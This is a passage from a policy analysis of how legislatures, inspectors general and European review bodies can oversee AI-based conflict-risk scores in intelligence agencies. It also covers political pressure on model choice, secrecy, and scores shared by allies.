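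Section 707 would fund research into how the agencies' use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation, for example through judgements that neglect other explanations or decisions made too quickly for anyone to verify. Researchers would have to start within 90 days of the act and brief Congress within 180 days. If they started on the last permitted day, they would have three months to build and run their simulations. That would be enough time to find some ways two warning systems might trigger each other's alerts, but not to measure how often it would happen.

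The House bill would make the chief AI officer a permanent post in law. Existing law gives duties to such an officer but doesn't create the post. The bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that inspectors general of cabinet departments have. The inspector general, Christopher Fox, argues that these powers would help to find misconduct sooner, preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. They would be valuable if someone had falsified an audit trail, but the inspector general needs statisticians more than powers of arrest to deal with the more common problem of badly tested scores.

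Overseers' own politics can also cause oversight to fail. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the Senate bill, called it "a dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight. The bill would end Senate confirmation of the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI, and it omits whistleblower protections found in earlier bills. Wyden also tried to amend the classified part of the bill, but the chairman ruled that his amendments had missed the committee's deadline. The committee upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8, so members never debated the activities the amendments addressed. Wyden welcomed, however, a provision to stop directors from blocking whistleblowers by withholding instructions on how to approach Congress safely. An analyst who saw a threshold changed for political reasons might need to approach Congress in this way.

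### Overseers built to check surveillance

In Europe, much of the law on intelligence oversight protects people from surveillance. A country's risk score can lead to a serious mistake without using any personal data, so the bodies that oversee surveillance may have no authority over the score.

| Body | Main job | Authority over a country score with no personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Reviews the use of surveillance powers | Only if the prime minister orders a wider review |
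| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Examines policy, spending and operations | Yes, with limits on current operations |
| TIB (Netherlands) | Approves intrusive powers before use | None |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Checks whether the services obey the law | Some, through a legal duty on data quality |
| Authorities under the EU AI Act | Enforce rules on AI products | None if the use is exclusively for national security |

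Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the prime minister direct the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review other work by MI5, MI6, GCHQ and military intelligence. That power doesn't cover the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes the assessments that a risk score is most likely to influence.

The commissioner may still have some authority over the data behind a score. A collection of millions of news articles contains many people's names, so it can count as a bulk personal dataset if an intelligence service holds it. Amendments in 2024 created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, and a judge approves the categories. The judge considers whether the service may hold and examine the articles, but not whether they predict coups.

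Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is better placed, because its remit includes the Joint Intelligence Organisation and Defence Intelligence. It can ask whether a scoring system is worth its cost and whether anyone tested it. It usually can't examine a current operation, ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the prime minister can require the committee to remove material from its published reports. Within these limits, the committee could review last year's alerts more easily than it could investigate a live warning.

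The Netherlands has the most promising rule for this purpose. Its 2017 intelligence act defines data to include non-personal data and makes the heads of the services responsible for the quality of data processing, including the algorithms and models. The CTIVD, which reviews whether the services act lawfully, could therefore ask whether anyone had tested a country score properly. It would have less basis for objecting to a score that was properly tested but not very useful. The TIB approves particular intrusive powers, such as hacking, so it would have a role only if the services wanted to use such a power to collect data for the model.

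The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells its conflict-risk score to insurers, the Act can apply to that version. The exclusion makes little difference to early warning, because the Act's strictest rules cover uses such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or asylum, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include forecasting wars. A European agency may still benefit indirectly, because the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document them.

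The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether. Parliaments that want the accuracy of warning systems checked will therefore need to assign the task explicitly to a national body. A privacy regulator would be suitable only if it also hired forecasters.

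### Political pressure and the CIA's retractions

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it had retracted or substantially revised 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade and found that these 19 failed the standards on tradecraft and political independence. An internal review led by Michael Ellis, the deputy director, agreed. Director John Ratcliffe said there was no room for bias and that the agency had a responsibility to correct the record.

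The CIA released redacted versions of three of the 19. The three concern women's role in violent white extremism (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). They date from three presidencies, including Trump's first, which suggests the board did not look only for work done under Democrats. But all three deal with gender, sexuality or race, subjects on which the present administration has strong views.

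Critics of the administration, by contrast, say that it is putting pressure on intelligence officers. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that officers are learning to keep quiet because others have been fired or lost their security clearances. In May 2025, for example, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. The council had recently contradicted the president's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

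The CIA's announcement doesn't settle whether the retractions removed bias or punished unwelcome subjects. It names the standards but doesn't explain how each product broke them, and 16 of the products remain secret. The board's predecessor criticised American analysis of the Soviet war scare, so a board outside the agency can do valuable work. But the president appoints its members, so being outside the CIA doesn't make it independent of the president. In a fairer test, reviewers of differing politics would separately mark specific faults in a random sample of reports before comparing notes.

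Risk scores seem at first to resist pressure from officials. Pressure alone can't change the output of a logistic regression, and with a proper audit trail, an official who wants a different number has to make a change that leaves a record. Retracting an old forecast also doesn't change whether it was right.

Pressure can still affect the choices people make around the score, such as which model to cite. Suppose an agency runs five equally good models, and their estimates for country X vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points. An official who always cites the highest of the five will report about 29% on average, and one who always cites the lowest will report about 11%. If the alert threshold is 20%, only the first figure triggers an alert, though neither official has altered any estimate. The remedy, as with repeated runs of a language model, is for the agency to fix the choice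 in advance and store every result.

A government can also avoid unwelcome warnings through its definition of the event being forecast. If it doesn't want to hear about repression in a friendly country, it can choose a score that counts only battle deaths, which would leave out the repression without falsifying any figures. The new presidential memorandum could give officials a reason to reject a model, because it prohibits AI that embeds "ideological bias" but doesn't define the term. Officials could apply it to a model whose forecasts are slanted, or to one whose forecasts they dislike. Before replacing a model on these grounds, an agency should show its overseers how the old and new models performed on the same past cases.

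Pressure is hardest to detect when it affects the data. If analysts and diplomats stop writing critical reports about a friendly government, a model that reads those reports will give the country a lower risk score. The Soviet RYAN programme had the opposite problem, because its officers sent in alarming reports that they did not believe. In both cases, the model turns reports distorted by fear into a score that looks impartial. An agency can check for this by comparing the score with one based only on outside sources.

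Overseers can also look for patterns in how analysts override the model's scores. Suppose analysts lower the score in 18 of 20 overrides for friendly governments, but in only 6 of 20 for rivals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. The gap would be a good reason to open the files and compare both sets of overrides with what happened, but it wouldn't prove political bias, because the model may overstate the danger in friendly countries.

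A model's score is harder to slant than a written assessment, but officials can more easily use it to obscure their own decisions. For example, a minister who says "the model shows no alert" sounds neutral, even if that minister asked for a higher alert threshold. Overseers should therefore receive a record of every change to the threshold, model or event definition, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

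### Secrecy and public accountability

Governments have good reasons to keep current risk scores secret. A leaked forecast giving a 40% chance of a coup could frighten investors, insult an ally or encourage the plotters. An adversary who saw the list of indicators would also know what to hide.

Secret forecasts can also be worth money. Federal News Network reports that American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket. Both intelligence bills would ban such betting. It can also distort warning, because a forecasting system that uses market prices can pick up an insider's bet. The system might then appear to have predicted an event when it had detected a leak, and a foreign government's system could detect the same leak.

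Much of the other information about a scoring system is less sensitive. An agency could publish the definition of the event being forecast, the type of model, the rules for using it and the name of the office that audits it. After the forecast period, it could also publish totals, for example that the system had raised 13 alerts in a year and that a conflict had followed three of them. This would give the public some idea of how useful the system is without naming the ten countries where no conflict followed.

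Under the Senate bill, the reports on novel uses of AI would be entirely classified, but the report on AI in targeting would be unclassified, with an optional secret annex. The latter format would suit reports on AI-based warning, which may need to protect the name of a country but seldom need to hide that a test exists. The House committee may also struggle to find out what a scoring system costs, because it complains that a significant amount of intelligence funding is missing from the documents that agencies send to justify their budgets.

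Publishing totals later is of little use if the agency can rewrite its old forecasts first. To make any changes detectable, the agency could give an overseer a cryptographic hash of each month's scores, a short code calculated from the file that would differ if even one figure changed. The agency should add a long random string to the file before calculating the code, so that nobody can discover the scores by trying likely values. Years later, the overseer can recalculate the code to check that the file is the original, without having held the secrets in the meantime.

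### Scores that come from an ally

Oversight is weakest when another country produces the score. A British committee has no power over an American agency or its supplier. Under British law, ministers can also withhold information from the Intelligence and Security Committee if it came from a foreign government that doesn't consent to its disclosure and they judge that national security requires withholding it. The committee could therefore see a British assessment without learning how an ally calculated the score behind it.

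In 2018 the review bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland jointly warned that their oversight stopped at national borders while intelligence services shared more and more data. They wanted to be able to discuss secret matters with one another. If those services shared a risk score, this would let one body check the model while another checked how its own government had used the score.

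An ally may also withdraw the score. The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Section 621 of the Senate bill would require the director to tell Congress within 48 hours of a decision to cut intelligence support to Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. That would help American overseers, but the section doesn't require anyone to notify the country losing the support.

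Section 620 is a better model for checking how a shared warning was used. If American agencies warned Ukraine of a Russian attack, the committees would learn within five days what the warning covered, when and how it was sent, and how Ukraine responded. An overseer can use those details to work out whether the forecast, the delivery or the response failed.

Leaders can also choose an ally's forecast over their own agencies' because they like it better. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Senator Michael Bennet wrote in comments attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that senior American officials had apparently discounted American assessments that differed from Israel's optimistic and mostly inaccurate projections of the war. He called for more bipartisan oversight to find out why. This is one senator's account, and it doesn't involve a risk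 score. But a government choosing among risk scores from several allies could make the same mistake, and an audit of its own agency's model wouldn't reveal it.

A sharing agreement should give the receiving country's overseers the definition of the event the model predicts, the test results by region, notice of every new version and permission to discuss the model with the ally's overseers. Some allies will refuse. The receiving agency can still use the model's score to decide where to collect more intelligence, but it shouldn't let a minister's decision rest on a number that nobody in its own country is allowed to check.
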